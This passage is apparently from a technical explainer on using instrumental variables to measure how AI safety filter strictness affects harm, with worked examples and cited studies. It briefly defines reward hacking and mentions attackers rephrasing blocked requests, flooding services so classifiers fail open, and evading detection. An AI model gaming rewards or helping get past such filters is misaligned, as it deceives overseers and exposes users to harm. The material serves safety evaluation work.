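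Team B's weight is zero, so removing Team B would not change the estimate, even though many curves would then fit the data. *Inference on Strongly Identified Functionals of Weakly Identified Functions* (2022) generalises this idea and provides estimates and confidence intervals for summaries that the data determine even when they do not determine the curve.

A regularized curve still causes trouble if the analyst simply reads the summary off it. The penalized estimate of 29.0, 16.4 and 12.9 implies a change of −0.54 instead of −0.60, because the penalty flattened the slope. Debiasing corrects this by checking the curve against the data. It adds the weighted average of the curve's errors:

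debiased estimate = estimate from the curve + average of a(z) × (y − estimated g(x))

Recorded harm exceeds the penalized curve's predictions by about 1.51 in Team A and 0.55 in Team C. With the weights above, the correction is ⅓ × (−0.2 × 1.51 + 0.2 × 0.55) = −0.06, and adding it to the curve's estimate gives −0.60. A small error in the curve changes the estimate and the correction by equal and opposite amounts, so these changes cancel. If the weights are also slightly wrong, the error left in the total depends on the product of the two errors, which is much smaller than either.

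In realistic problems the analyst doesn't know the weights. Bakhitov's method learns them from the requirement that they reproduce the summary for a long list of trial curves, with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. To construct a confidence interval, the analyst then

1. splits the data into parts, say five,
2. estimates the curve and the weights for each part using only the other four,
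3. calculates the two terms of the debiased estimate for every unit, and
4. averages them, and uses their spread across units to calculate the standard error.

Splitting the data prevents a flexible model from hiding its errors by fitting the same units on which the analyst checks it.

Bakhitov tested the method on simulated data in which the true average slope was 1. For the version with two explanatory variables, the table gives the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained that value.

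| Observations | Read off the curve | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.3% | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.8% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 94.4% |

Without the correction, more data made the intervals less likely to contain the true value, because they narrowed faster than the bias shrank. A regression on a large confounded log similarly gives a narrow interval around the wrong value. The correlation between each instrument and its variable was 0.8 (an R² of 0.64), far stronger than in either of Newey's applications. Debiasing will probably work less well for a developer with a weak instrument.

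Researchers can combine debiasing with the assumption that the curve is monotone. In simulations, Chen, Cheng and Fang (*Debiased Machine Learning*, 2026) found that shape restrictions such as monotonicity generally improved both estimates and confidence intervals, and that adding more restrictions helped more.

When there are more teams than settings, the equations may have no exact solution. With four teams and three settings, the analyst has four equations and three unknowns, and if one team affects harm slightly other than through its filter setting, no curve satisfies all four. Shen, Kallus and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Analysis Without Structural Equations*, consider such small failures likely in practice and warn that methods which assume an exact solution can then break down. They instead define the target using the curve that fits the equations best,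 and construct debiased intervals that are valid for that target even when no exact solution exists. The target is the usual causal summary if there is an exact solution. Otherwise, how close it is to the filter's real effect depends on how badly the instrument fails.

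## What could serve as an instrument for a safety setting?

All the estimators described so far require a valid instrument. The worked example used a variable called z, but a developer has to find an instrument in its own operations. It has to change the setting (relevance), be unrelated to unobserved risk (independence) and affect harm only through the setting (exclusion).

*Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (Danieli, Nevo and colleagues, 2023) expresses the last two requirements in terms of Y(z,x), the harm a unit would have if its instrument were fixed at z and its setting at x. Independence means that the instrument values units actually receive are unrelated to Y(z,x). Exclusion means that Y(z,x) = Y(x), so changing the instrument while holding the setting fixed would not change harm. A lottery guarantees independence but not exclusion, because winning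 can affect harm in ways other than through the setting.

If either requirement fails, the size of the error depends on how far the instrument moves the setting. For an instrument that is either on or off, the linear method gives

estimate = b + h/s

where b is the true slope, s is the change in the average setting when the instrument switches on, and h is the change in average harm for every reason other than the setting. A valid instrument has h = 0. If h is 1 harm per 100,000 conversations, the error is 2 when the instrument moves the setting by half a step, and 20 when it moves it by a twentieth of a step.

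Researchers have proposed using instruments in training language models. Frauen and colleagues cite a framework by Xia and colleagues (2024) that uses them to remove confounding during alignment training, which adapts a model to human preferences. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests them as a remedy for reward hacking, where a model earns high scores through long answers or a confident tone without giving people what they want. Because these proposals concern training, neither supplies an instrument for the strictness of a filter.

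### Candidates in a deployed service

| Candidate | What it shifts | Range of x | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized default | Settings of customers who keep the default | Lowest to highest default offered | The default changes customers' behavior in other ways |
| Order of a staged rollout | When each customer gets a new threshold | The old and new thresholds only | The developer puts risky customers first or last |
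| Randomly assigned reviewer | Decisions on borderline requests for looser safeguards | The access levels that reviewers can grant | Reviewers also give advice or impose conditions |
| Classifier outage or rate limit | Which filter or model handles a request | From the usual setting to no filter, a total block or a backup | Attacks and busy periods cause outages |
| Score cutoff | Filtering of units just past the cutoff | The settings on either side of the cutoff | Users learn to stay below it |
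| Past A/B tests | The average setting in each test group | Usually a narrow band around the current setting | Tests change several things at once |

A randomized default looks like the most promising instrument, because the developer controls the randomization and can assign as many different defaults as it likes. Spreading several defaults across the setting's range can let it estimate a curve relating the setting to harm, rather than the single slope that two defaults give. Customers can still choose another setting, which a fixed random threshold would not allow. Those with unusual needs may do so on the first day, in which case the randomization mostly affects customers who never open the settings page. If filters work differently for these two groups, the estimate will describe the effect for customers who keep the default.

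Exclusion can still fail here. Suppose a customer starts on the strict default, rewrites its prompts to avoid refusals and loosens the filter a week later. It now has the same setting as a customer that started on the lenient default, but its prompts are different because of the default. An analyst can reduce this problem by treating the whole history of settings as x, but this makes estimation harder.

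A staged rollout would satisfy independence if the developer ordered customers by lottery or by the last digit of an account number. But a developer worried about harm has good reason to protect its riskiest customers first, and a comparison of early and late waves would then have the same confounding as the original regression. Once the last wave has the new threshold, the order no longer affects anyone's setting, so the useful data come only from the weeks between the first and last waves.

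### A release date as an instrument

Customers don't choose when a new model is released, so a release may look like a usable rollout. Suppose a release moves every customer to the new model on the same day and also makes the filter half a step stricter. With the true slope of −6 from the worked example, the stricter filter prevents 3 harms per 100,000 conversations.

The new model is also more capable, so the dangerous answers that get past the filter are more useful to an attacker. If this adds 5 harms, total harm rises by 2 and the estimate is 2/0.5 = +4 per step. If the new model instead refuses more of the dangerous requests on its own, and this removes 5 harms, total harm falls by 8 and the estimate is −16 per step. The release of Fable 5.1 combined changes of this kind.

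Giving the new model to a random half of customers would remove other differences between the two periods, such as what was in the news, but those customers would still get the new capabilities and the stricter filter together. The developer would have to vary them separately, for example by giving some customers the new model with the old filter.

### Score cutoffs

Some safeguards switch on when a score reaches a fixed value. If accounts with a risk score of 70 get enhanced filters and accounts with a score of 69 do not, an analyst can compare later harm in the two groups, as with requests on either side of a blocking threshold. Researchers have used such a cutoff to study comment moderation on Facebook.

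The comparison fails if something else happens at 70, such as a warning email or a human review. For cutoffs on individual requests, manipulation is the greater danger. An attacker can rephrase a blocked request until it passes, so the requests just below the threshold may include those from the most determined attackers.

### Randomly assigned reviewers

Human reviewers decide some settings, such as whether a security firm gets looser cybersecurity safeguards. Some reviewers approve more readily than others. If the developer assigns applications to reviewers at random, an applicant's setting depends partly on which reviewer they get. An analyst can then compare later harm between applicants who had lenient reviewers and those who had strict ones.

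Economists call this a leniency design and have applied it to judges, doctors and patent examiners. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, illustrate it with 32,514 first-time patent applications by US startups. Many groups of examiners in the patent office assign applications by the last digit of the serial number, which is unrelated to the invention's quality. Each group handles different technologies, so examiners have to be compared within the same group and year. A developer that sends biology applications to a biologist would likewise have to compare reviewers within a subject.

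Exclusion requires that reviewers affect harm only through the access they grant. A reviewer who also tells applicants how to secure their accounts would violate it. A slow reviewer might also violate it, if applicants change their plans while they wait. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest using the length of the review as an outcome, to see whether reviewers who approve more also work faster or slower.

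A large team of reviewers creates a statistical problem as well. The analyst has to estimate each reviewer's leniency from past decisions, and an applicant's own decision is one of them. Some of the applicant's hidden risk therefore gets into the instrument. When the reviewers explain little of the variation in settings, two-stage least squares keeps a share of the ordinary regression's bias equal to about

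1/F

where F is the average value of the first-stage F statistic, which measures how clearly the instruments affect the setting. It averages about 1 for useless instruments. The common rule that F should exceed 10 keeps the remaining bias below roughly a tenth.

Suppose 200 reviewers handle 50 applications each and explain 1% of the variation in settings. F is then about 1.5, so two-thirds of the regression's bias remains. If that bias is 7.2, as in the worked example, two-stage least squares gives a slope of about −1.2 instead of the true −6. An analyst can correct this by leaving each applicant's own decision out when calculating the reviewer's leniency. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend a version called UJIVE, which stays approximately unbiased even when F is small. In the patent data, the two-stage estimates fell between those of ordinary regression and UJIVE. Their standard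 errors were three to four times smaller than UJIVE's, so on their own they would have looked precise.

If looser access has a larger effect for some applicants than for others, the design also requires monotonicity. In its strict form, this means that if a reviewer would approve an applicant, every more lenient reviewer must approve that applicant too. This fails if one reviewer worries mainly about biology and another about hacking, or if some reviewers make more mistakes than others. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. They also show that a weaker condition is enough: for each applicant, the reviewers who would approve must be more lenient on average than those who would refuse.

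Data can contradict the assumptions of a leniency design. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) applied a new test to court records and rejected those assumptions for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases.

### Outages and rate limits

A freeCodeCamp tutorial uses rate limits as an instrument for model routing. When the better model reaches its limit, the system sends the query to a cheaper one, whatever the user asked. In the tutorial's synthetic log of 50,000 users, the better model's true effect is a 6 percentage point increase in task completion. Ordinary regression estimates 3.3 points, and the instrumental variable estimate is 6.0. But the code draws the rate limits at random, so the result shows that the arithmetic works, not that real rate limits are unrelated to what users ask.

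For a safety setting, the closest equivalent is a classifier outage. During an outage, some systems "fail open" and let requests through unfiltered, while others "fail closed" and block everything. An outage can therefore move the setting much further than any deliberate change would, which would make it a strong instrument if outages were accidents.

Attackers can also cause outages. Suppose an outage moves the average setting by two steps, and the true slope is again −6. Half of the outages are accidents. In the other half, attackers flood the service to overload the classifier, and their own requests add 30 harms per 100,000 conversations. The attackers therefore add an average of 15 harms per 100,000 conversations across all outages.

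| | Change in setting | Change in harm from the setting | Change from the attackers | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails open | −2 | +12 | +15 | −13.5 |
| Fails closed | +2 | −12 | +15 | +1.5 |

The same attacks make the filter look more than twice as effective as it is in one system and harmful in the other. (The second row describes a system that switches to a stricter backup, because one that blocked everything would have no harm to record.) The analyst could drop outages that the security team traced to an attack, but outages caused by unnoticed attacks would stay in the data.

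Ordinary busy periods cause a milder version of the problem, because the mix of users may differ between peak hours and night. Rate limits that send requests to another model violate exclusion in the same way as a model release, because the second model has its own capabilities and refusal training.

### Past A/B tests

If a company constantly tests product changes on random groups of users, some of those tests will have changed how much the filter blocks, on purpose or by accident, so a user's test group can serve as the instrument. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) examines this approach with data from 798 test groups at Facebook. When the groups are equal in size, two-stage least squares is equivalent to plotting each group's average outcome against its average setting and fitting a line through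 the points, and testing systems usually store these averages already.

The drawback is that many tests barely change the setting. By chance, one group will contain slightly more dangerous users than another, and since danger influences settings, its average setting will be slightly stricter too. This is the original confounding on a small scale. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove it, as Peysakhovich and Eckles prove. With the numbers from the worked example, their formula for the bias becomes

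bias = (7.2/n) / (0.75/n + s²)

where n is the number of users in each group and s is now the standard deviation, across tests, of the tests' true effects on the average setting. With an unlimited number of tests, the estimated slope would be:

| Users per group | Typical effect of a test on the setting (s) | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | +0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | −3.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | −5.8 |
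| True slope | | −6.0 |

Peysakhovich and Eckles reduce the bias by discarding tests whose effect on the setting is too small to distinguish from chance. To decide how many to discard, they split every test group in half and check how well the settings in one half predict the outcomes in the other. In simulations based on the Facebook groups, two-stage least squares had a squared error more than 70% lower than ordinary regression, and discarding weak tests lowered it further.

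Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, extend the idea to a whole curve. For any proposed curve, they split each test group in half, calculate the average prediction error in each half, and multiply the two. They then choose the curve that makes the average product across groups small, with a penalty like the one described earlier. The two halves contain different users, so their chance errors are unrelated and average out across the products. Squaring the whole group's average error would instead count chance errors as evidence against the curve.

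A finite collection of tests cannot determine the harm rate at every setting on a continuous dial. According to *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025), the data identify the effect of a planned change if the spread of settings it would produce is a weighted combination of the spreads in past tests. If no past test put anyone above x = 1, no combination can identify the harm rate at x = 2. A developer that has tested only minor adjustments can therefore learn about other minor adjustments, but not about removing the filter. Larger collections of varied tests cover more of the possible plans, and the paper shows how to estimate an approximation that improves as tests accumulate.

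Exclusion is the more serious worry, because a test that rewrites the assistant's hidden instructions may change refusals, the length of answers and the kind of user who stays. Peysakhovich and Eckles call such tests "fat hand" interventions. They propose measuring every affected variable and estimating all the effects together, which requires tests that change the variables in different combinations. The method of Bibaut and colleagues allows for some unmeasured routes from the test to harm, but only if other measurements reflect those routes well enough. A developer with good records of what each test changed could also use only the tests that changed the filter and nothing else.

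### Checking a proposed instrument

Of the three requirements, an analyst can test only relevance directly. The usual check for independence is balance, meaning that customers with different values of the instrument looked alike beforehand. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend running the same instrumental-variable estimate with an earlier characteristic as the outcome, so that any imbalance is on the same scale as the effect. For a filter, the natural choice is last month's harm. If the estimate for last month's harm is −4 per step, an estimated effect of −6 per step on this month's harm is hard to believe.

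This check is weak when harm is rare. If the standard error is 3 per 100,000, the analyst will often miss an imbalance as large as the effect. The comparison is more precise for common events, such as requests that the classifier flagged last month.

Danieli and colleagues call earlier outcomes of this kind negative control outcomes. The same idea works with placebo instruments, which resemble the real instrument but don't affect the setting. One study they discuss used US wheat production as an instrument for food aid, to estimate the aid's effect on conflict. Its placebo was orange production, which depends on similar weather but plays no part in food aid. If the instrument is classifier outages, a developer could use billing system outages as the placebo. If harm rises during those too, attacks or busy periods are probably affecting both outages and harm.

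When testing whether billing outages predict harm, the analyst has to control for classifier outages, because the two systems may often fail together. If they do, then without this control billing outages would predict harm even if classifier outages were a valid instrument. Danieli and colleagues found that only 24% of the highly cited economics papers with such a placebo test controlled for the original instrument.

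Another check is to compare instruments. If a lottery over defaults gives an estimate of −6 and classifier outages give −13.5, at least one instrument is flawed, or the filter's effect differs between the customers and settings that each instrument affects. Agreement is reassuring when the instruments have little in common, but outages and rate limits could give similar estimates because the same attacks caused both.

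None of these checks can prove exclusion. In the worked example, raising z by one unit makes the setting half a step stricter and reduces harm by 3. Each step of strictness might remove 6 harms, or the filter might do nothing and each unit of z might remove 3 harms by some other route. With a suitable amount of hidden confounding, both explanations fit every average and correlation in the log exactly.

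Gunsilius (2018), in *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables*, proves more generally that if the setting is continuous and the analyst assumes nothing about the form of the relationships, any pattern of data is compatible with a valid instrument. The analyst therefore could not detect an invalid one even with an infinite log. Assuming that the relationships are continuous makes some violations detectable in principle. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* proposes a test for additive models. Valid instruments pass it if completeness holds, but some invalid ones also pass unless further conditions hold.

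When there are only a few preset settings, the data can show that an instrument is invalid without such assumptions. Suppose 80% of Team A's conversations are on strict and harmless, while 80% of Team B's are on strict and harmful. If the lottery gave both teams the same mix of conversations, at least 80% would have to be harmless under strict and at least 80% harmful under strict, which is impossible because the two shares add up to more than 100%. This test can rarely reject an instrument for real safeguards. When only 40 conversations in 100,000 are harmful, the two shares can exceed 100% only if one team puts nearly every conversation on the same setting.

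The case for exclusion therefore depends on knowing how the instrument works. Before looking at any test statistic, an auditor should ask the people who run the rollout or assign the reviewers what else changes with the setting.

### How much data rare harm requires

Even a perfect instrument needs a lot of data when the outcome is rare. Count each conversation as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. At a baseline of 40 per 100,000, the variance of this outcome is about 0.0004. If x is in standard deviations and R² is the share of its variation that the instrument explains, the number of conversations needed for a given standard error is

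n = 0.0004 / (R² × SE²)

*Sample size and power calculations in Mendelian randomization* (Burgess, 2014) gives similar calculations for genetic studies with one instrument and a yes-or-no outcome. The results also depend on the effect size and the squared correlation between the instrument and the exposure.

A standard error of 3 per 100,000 is 0.00003. The table uses the R² values from Newey's two applications, household spending and quarter of birth.

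| First-stage R² | Conversations for a standard error of 3 | Conversations for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 million | 3.5 million |
| 0.00133 | 334 million | 655 million |

The figures in the last column are larger because, with a standard error of 3, an analyst would detect a true effect of 6 only about half the time. The 1.8 million conversations would include about 700 harmful ones, which someone would have to identify. These figures are for a straight line, and Newey showed that curvature is harder to detect.

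The rule that F should exceed 10 doesn't protect against this problem. With an R² of 0.00133, F reaches 10 at about 7,500 conversations. The standard error would then be about 630 harms per 100,000, more than a hundred times the effect.

The calculation also assumes that conversations are independent and that each has its own draw of the instrument. Defaults, reviewers and rollout waves apply to a whole customer. If the chemistry forum draws a lenient default, all its conversations go into the lenient group together, and chance has far fewer opportunities to balance the groups. Let V be the variance of underlying harm rates across customers and m the number of conversations per customer. For customers of equal size, the number needed is

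customers = (V + 0.0004/m) / (R² × SE²)

Suppose these rates have a standard deviation of 40 per 100,000, as large as the average itself. With an R² of 0.25 and a standard error of 3, the requirements are:

| Conversations per customer | Customers | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,489 | 2.5 million |
| 10,000 | 889 | 8.9 million |
| 100,000 | 729 | 73 million |

The developer needs at least 711 customers, no matter how long the log is. With an R² of 0.00133, it would need at least 134,000. Adjusting for each customer's harm before the lottery can lower these numbers, because it removes some of the lasting differences between customers.

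Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' general rule is to cluster standard errors at the level at which assignment varies. If one reviewer handles all of a day's applications, the errors should be clustered by day. An outage affects every request at once, so ten outages provide roughly ten independent draws of the instrument, even if they cover millions of conversations.

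## Which errors would remain even with a valid instrument?

Even if the developer assigns settings by a perfect lottery, which removes confounding, the log still misses some harm, and the share it captures can depend on the setting. If true harm falls from 30 per 100,000 conversations at the lenient setting to 12 at the strict one, while detection rises from 40% to 90%, recorded harm falls only from 12 to 10.8. The instrumental-variable estimate of the fall in recorded harm, 1.2, is correct, but the strict setting actually prevents 18 harms per 100,000 conversations.

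Detection can easily rise with strictness because the same classifiers often both detect harm and enforce the safety setting. For example, Anthropic applies enhanced filters to repeat offenders by making its detection models more sensitive.

In the example, true harm falls by a factor of 2.5 and detection rises by a factor of 2.25. If detection had started at 30%, recorded harm would have risen from 9 to 10.8. Detection can also fall as settings tighten, for instance if attackers learn to word requests so that the classifier misses them. If it fell from 90% to 40%, recorded harm would drop from 27 to 4.8, an 82% reduction, while true harm would fall by only 60%.

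Differences in detection between settings can also bias the estimate for an intermediate setting. In the three-team example, let detection be 40% at lenient, 65% at medium and 90% at strict. If every customer had the same setting, recorded harm would be 12 at lenient, 11.7 at medium and 10.8 at strict. But solving the equations with the teams' recorded averages gives 12, 14.7 and 10.8, so medium looks like the worst setting. The additive model fails because detection scales hidden danger too, so a dangerous customer adds more recorded harm under a strict setting than under a lenient one.

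Errors that don't depend on the setting are easier to handle. *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (2019) shows that such errors in the outcome pull the estimate toward zero, while errors in recording the instrument cause no bias. Errors in recording the setting exaggerate the effect, because they weaken the measured first stage without changing the reduced form. If there were two settings and 10% of records showed the wrong one, the estimate would be 25% too large. For errors that depend on the other variables, the paper uses sensitivity analysis, recalculating the result under a range of assumed errors.

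### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested a prompt meant to reduce unsafe overconfidence in clinical answers. On the same 1,200 pairs of answers, the prompt cut the share judged unsafe by 24.7 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge and by 13.1 points with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4-nano judged more answers unsafe than Sonnet did, by 54 points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 points for answers from Grok 4.3. If a filter passes flagged requests to a weaker model, a stricter setting gives the judge more of that model's answers, so the judge's error rate may change.

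The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of identical items. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer that tightens a filter and updates the judge's policy at the same time may therefore record more harm from the same conversations. When harm is this rare, 20 extra false alarms per 100,000 conversations would hide the whole reduction of 18.

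Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives a formula for this kind of error. It applies to a judge that passes or fails answers from an old and a new version of a system. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad answers that it fails. The measured effect is

(Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true effect + (Se₁ − Se₀) × p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀) × (1 − p₁)

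where 0 marks the old version, 1 marks the new one, and p₁ is the new version's share of good answers. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, only the first term remains. The measured effect is then too small but has the right sign, provided the judge is better than random.

In Schultzberg's example, the new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly identifies 95% of bad answers from both versions (its specificity), but it recognizes 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one (its sensitivity). The measured effect is 0.85 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 percentage points, so the improvement appears as a slight decline. One known cause of such differences in judge accuracy is that language models tend to favor their own writing.

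Judging more answers doesn't remove this bias. If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. To correct the estimate, people have to label samples from both versions. The same formula applies when the judge scores live traffic in a randomized test, so randomizing the settings doesn't prevent the bias.

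### Outcomes that nobody observes

A blocked request gets no answer, so nobody learns what the answer would have led to. This causes no error in the harm rate, because an answer that was never given did no harm. It is a problem when the developer wants to know which blocked requests were dangerous, perhaps to retrain the classifier or loosen the filter on some topics. Counting every block as a prevented harm would overstate the benefit, because some blocked requests would have received safe replies, as in the Jev test.

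Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) addresses it by using differences between decision-makers as an instrument. A lenient reviewer allows some requests that a strict one would block, and the outcomes of those requests supply some of the missing data. Suppose the most lenient reviewer allows 80 out of every 100 similar requests, and 4 of the 80 cause harm. We don't know how many of the other 20 would have caused harm, so the number of dangerous requests among the 100 is between 4 and 24.

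*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows such a range to a single answer under two assumptions. The first is that cases with and without observed outcomes are alike once the analyst accounts for their recorded traits. This fails if a reviewer acted on information missing from the log. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of being allowed, which fails for requests that every reviewer blocks.

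The way a company launches changes can create a similar gap. Schultzberg studies a rule that uses offline test scores to decide which changes to launch immediately, which to drop and which to send to an A/B test. In the main example, the rule launches changes that raise the score by at least 2.94 points and drops those that lower it by at least 3.02. It is meant to ensure that fewer than 10% of launched changes bring no benefit. Once the rule is in use, the company measures real outcomes only for the changes it sends to an A/B test, so it can't check whether large score gains still help users.

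Schultzberg simulated what happens when developers' changes start to raise the score without improving the outcome. The share of launched changes that brought no benefit rose to 31%, and a monitor of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Auditing a random 40% of launches with an A/B test raised the detection rate to 96%. A developer that releases filter updates whenever a safety benchmark improves would be taking the same risk.

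Unlike the reviewers, the launch rule selects on a score that the company has recorded, so under Schultzberg's statistical model the company can still estimate how scores relate to outcomes. But without audits, it can't check whether the model holds for the changes it launches untested.

Schultzberg also applied the method to headline experiments from the media site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the effect on the rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even after a correction for sampling noise. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have gone to an A/B test. Clarity and clicks are different goals, and the result doesn't imply that safety scores are equally uninformative. But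 both measurements were fairly precise, so precision alone doesn't make a score a good substitute for the outcome.

Two mistakes can make a score look better than it is. One is to pool different kinds of changes. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds, where the score explains none of the variation in outcomes within each kind but 81% when an analyst pools them. The other is to calculate the score and the outcome from the same conversations, because their errors are then likely to be correlated. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.5, a score that explained 60% of the variation appeared to explain 98%. A developer may have this problem if it also uses its filter's classifier to count harm.

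### Attackers who move and users who leave

Using the response function g means assuming that one customer's setting doesn't affect another customer's harm. This assumption fails if an attacker blocked by one customer's strict filter moves to a different customer's assistant. Rephrasing the blocked request in the same account that week doesn't violate it, because any resulting harm still counts toward the customer with the strict filter.

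Suppose a lottery gives half of all customers a strict filter and the other half a lenient one. With the lenient filter everywhere, each customer would have 30 harms per 100,000 conversations. The strict filter drives away attackers responsible for 10 of those 30. If those attackers all move to assistants with the lenient filter, the logged rates are 20 under the strict filter and 40 under the lenient one. The estimated effect is −20, although total harm has not changed.

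This lottery can't show what would happen if every customer had the strict filter. Attackers might give up, find a wording that works, or switch to another company's model, where the harm would continue but the log would not record it. They also need time to adapt, so a short test may overstate the lasting effect.

*Causal Spillover Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (2020) shows that with spillovers, the usual instrumental-variable ratio is generally a weighted sum of direct and spillover effects, with weights that add up to more than one. An analyst can separate the two effects in some designs, for example when only units assigned to a treatment can get it.

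A mass ban on Reddit shows how an intervention can change the population. In June 2020 the site closed around 2,000 communities over persistent toxicity and hate speech. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,540 regular members of the 15 most popular banned communities, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit over the seven months before and after the ban. After the ban, 15.6% stopped commenting altogether, compared with about 2% of a baseline group from large communities that stayed open.

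The users who left had been more toxic, with an average score of 0.167 on a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed. Average toxicity among those who stayed fell by 4.1%, to 0.141. An analyst who averaged over whoever was active would find a fall from 0.150 to 0.141, or 6%, about a third of which comes from departures. The averages also don't show that some users became more toxic. Among those who stayed, 5% had scores that rose by more than 0.1, which is around 70% of the average.

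Cima and colleagues presume that many users who left went to other platforms, where their toxicity would not appear in the data. They also assume that the ban did not affect the baseline group, because no user belonged to both groups. This may not hold, because members of the banned communities kept commenting elsewhere on Reddit, where baseline users could encounter them. One community, r/donaldtrump, had been nearly inactive and grew rapidly after the ban.

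With AI filters, customers who leave can also distort the harm rate by shrinking its denominator. Suppose a stricter filter cuts the number of harmful conversations from 40 to 30, but its refusals drive customers away and total conversations fall from 100,000 to 70,000. The harm rate rises from 40 to about 43 per 100,000, even though the number of harmful conversations fell by a quarter. The analyst can avoid this by counting harms per customer in each arm of the lottery, including customers who have left.

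### Customers who respond differently

Suppose that a stricter filter prevents the same proportion of harm for every customer, instead of the same number of harms as in the additive model. Let medium remove 40% of a customer's harm and strict 60%. Half of the customers are low-risk, with 10 harms per 100,000 conversations at lenient, and half are high-risk, with 50. The response function is then 30, 18 and 12, as before. The three teams also keep their overall shares of each setting, but now staff give high-risk customers stricter settings:

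| | Low-risk customers (lenient / medium / strict) | High-risk customers (lenient / medium / strict) | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80% / 20% / 0% | 40% / 40% / 20% | 22.6 |
| Team B | 50% / 40% / 10% | 10% / 40% / 50% | 17.4 |
| Team C | 20% / 40% / 40% | 0% / 20% / 80% | 14.0 |

Solving the three equations gives 29.6 harms at lenient, 12.0 at medium and 12.4 at strict. Strict looks slightly worse than medium even though the lottery is valid and there is no sampling error. Because staff use the filter where it prevents the most harm, each team has less harm than it would if staff ignored risk. The reductions are 2.0, 2.4 and 1.6 harms, and these small differences grow when the analyst undoes the averaging.

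*Conditional Moment Restrictions and Triangular Simultaneous Equations* (Hahn and Ridder, 2011) proves that the integral equation in general identifies the average structural function, g, only if the unobserved influences enter separately from the setting. An earlier version (Hahn and Ridder, 2008) adds that the equation doesn't identify the average slope either. So estimates for small changes across the board, which were easy to make in the additive model, are no longer guaranteed to be correct. In this example the error is small. For the plan that moves a tenth of lenient and medium customers up one setting, the estimated change is −0.57 instead of −0.60.

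An instrument can give a worse estimate than the regression it is meant to correct. *Testing for homogeneous treatment effects in linear and nonparametric instrumental variable models* (Beyhum, Florens and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be adapted to a lottery in which half of customers get a strict default and half a lenient one. Half of customers choose the lenient setting whatever their default, a quarter choose the strict setting, and a quarter keep the default they are given. Suppose the strict setting prevents 24 harms per 100,000 for customers who keep the default and none for the others. The average effect is then −6 per 100,000, but regression gives −8 and the instrument gives −24.

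The −24 is correct for customers who keep the default. A developer needs that number to choose a default, but needs the −6 to decide whether to make the strict setting compulsory.

Other designs produce averages of this kind with different weights. *Doubly Robust Identification of Causal Effects of a Continuous Treatment* (2023) considers a continuous dial and an instrument with few values. Its method estimates an average over the units whose settings respond to the instrument, with more weight on units whose settings move further. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that when an analyst combines many A/B tests with small effects, the linear estimate approximately weights each test's slope by the square of the test's effect on the setting. If one test moved the setting by 0.1 where the slope is −2, and another moved it by 0.3 where the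 slope is −10, the estimate is −9.2.

Beyhum and colleagues also propose a test of whether the setting's effect varies between customers. The analyst picks a customer trait that is unrelated to the lottery, such as industry, and subtracts the estimated effect of the setting from each customer's harm. If the effect is the same for everyone, the remaining harm should be unrelated to the lottery within every industry. The test can miss differences in effect that are unrelated to the chosen trait.

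### When no curve fits

Varying effects can also leave the equations without a solution. Suppose the last three-team example also had a Team D, with the same overall shares as Team B but with staff who ignore risk. Both kinds of customers would then have a 30% chance of lenient, 40% of medium and 30% of strict. Team D's average harm would be 19.8, compared with 17.4 for Team B. Because the two teams have the same shares, any single curve implies the same average harm for both, so no curve fits.

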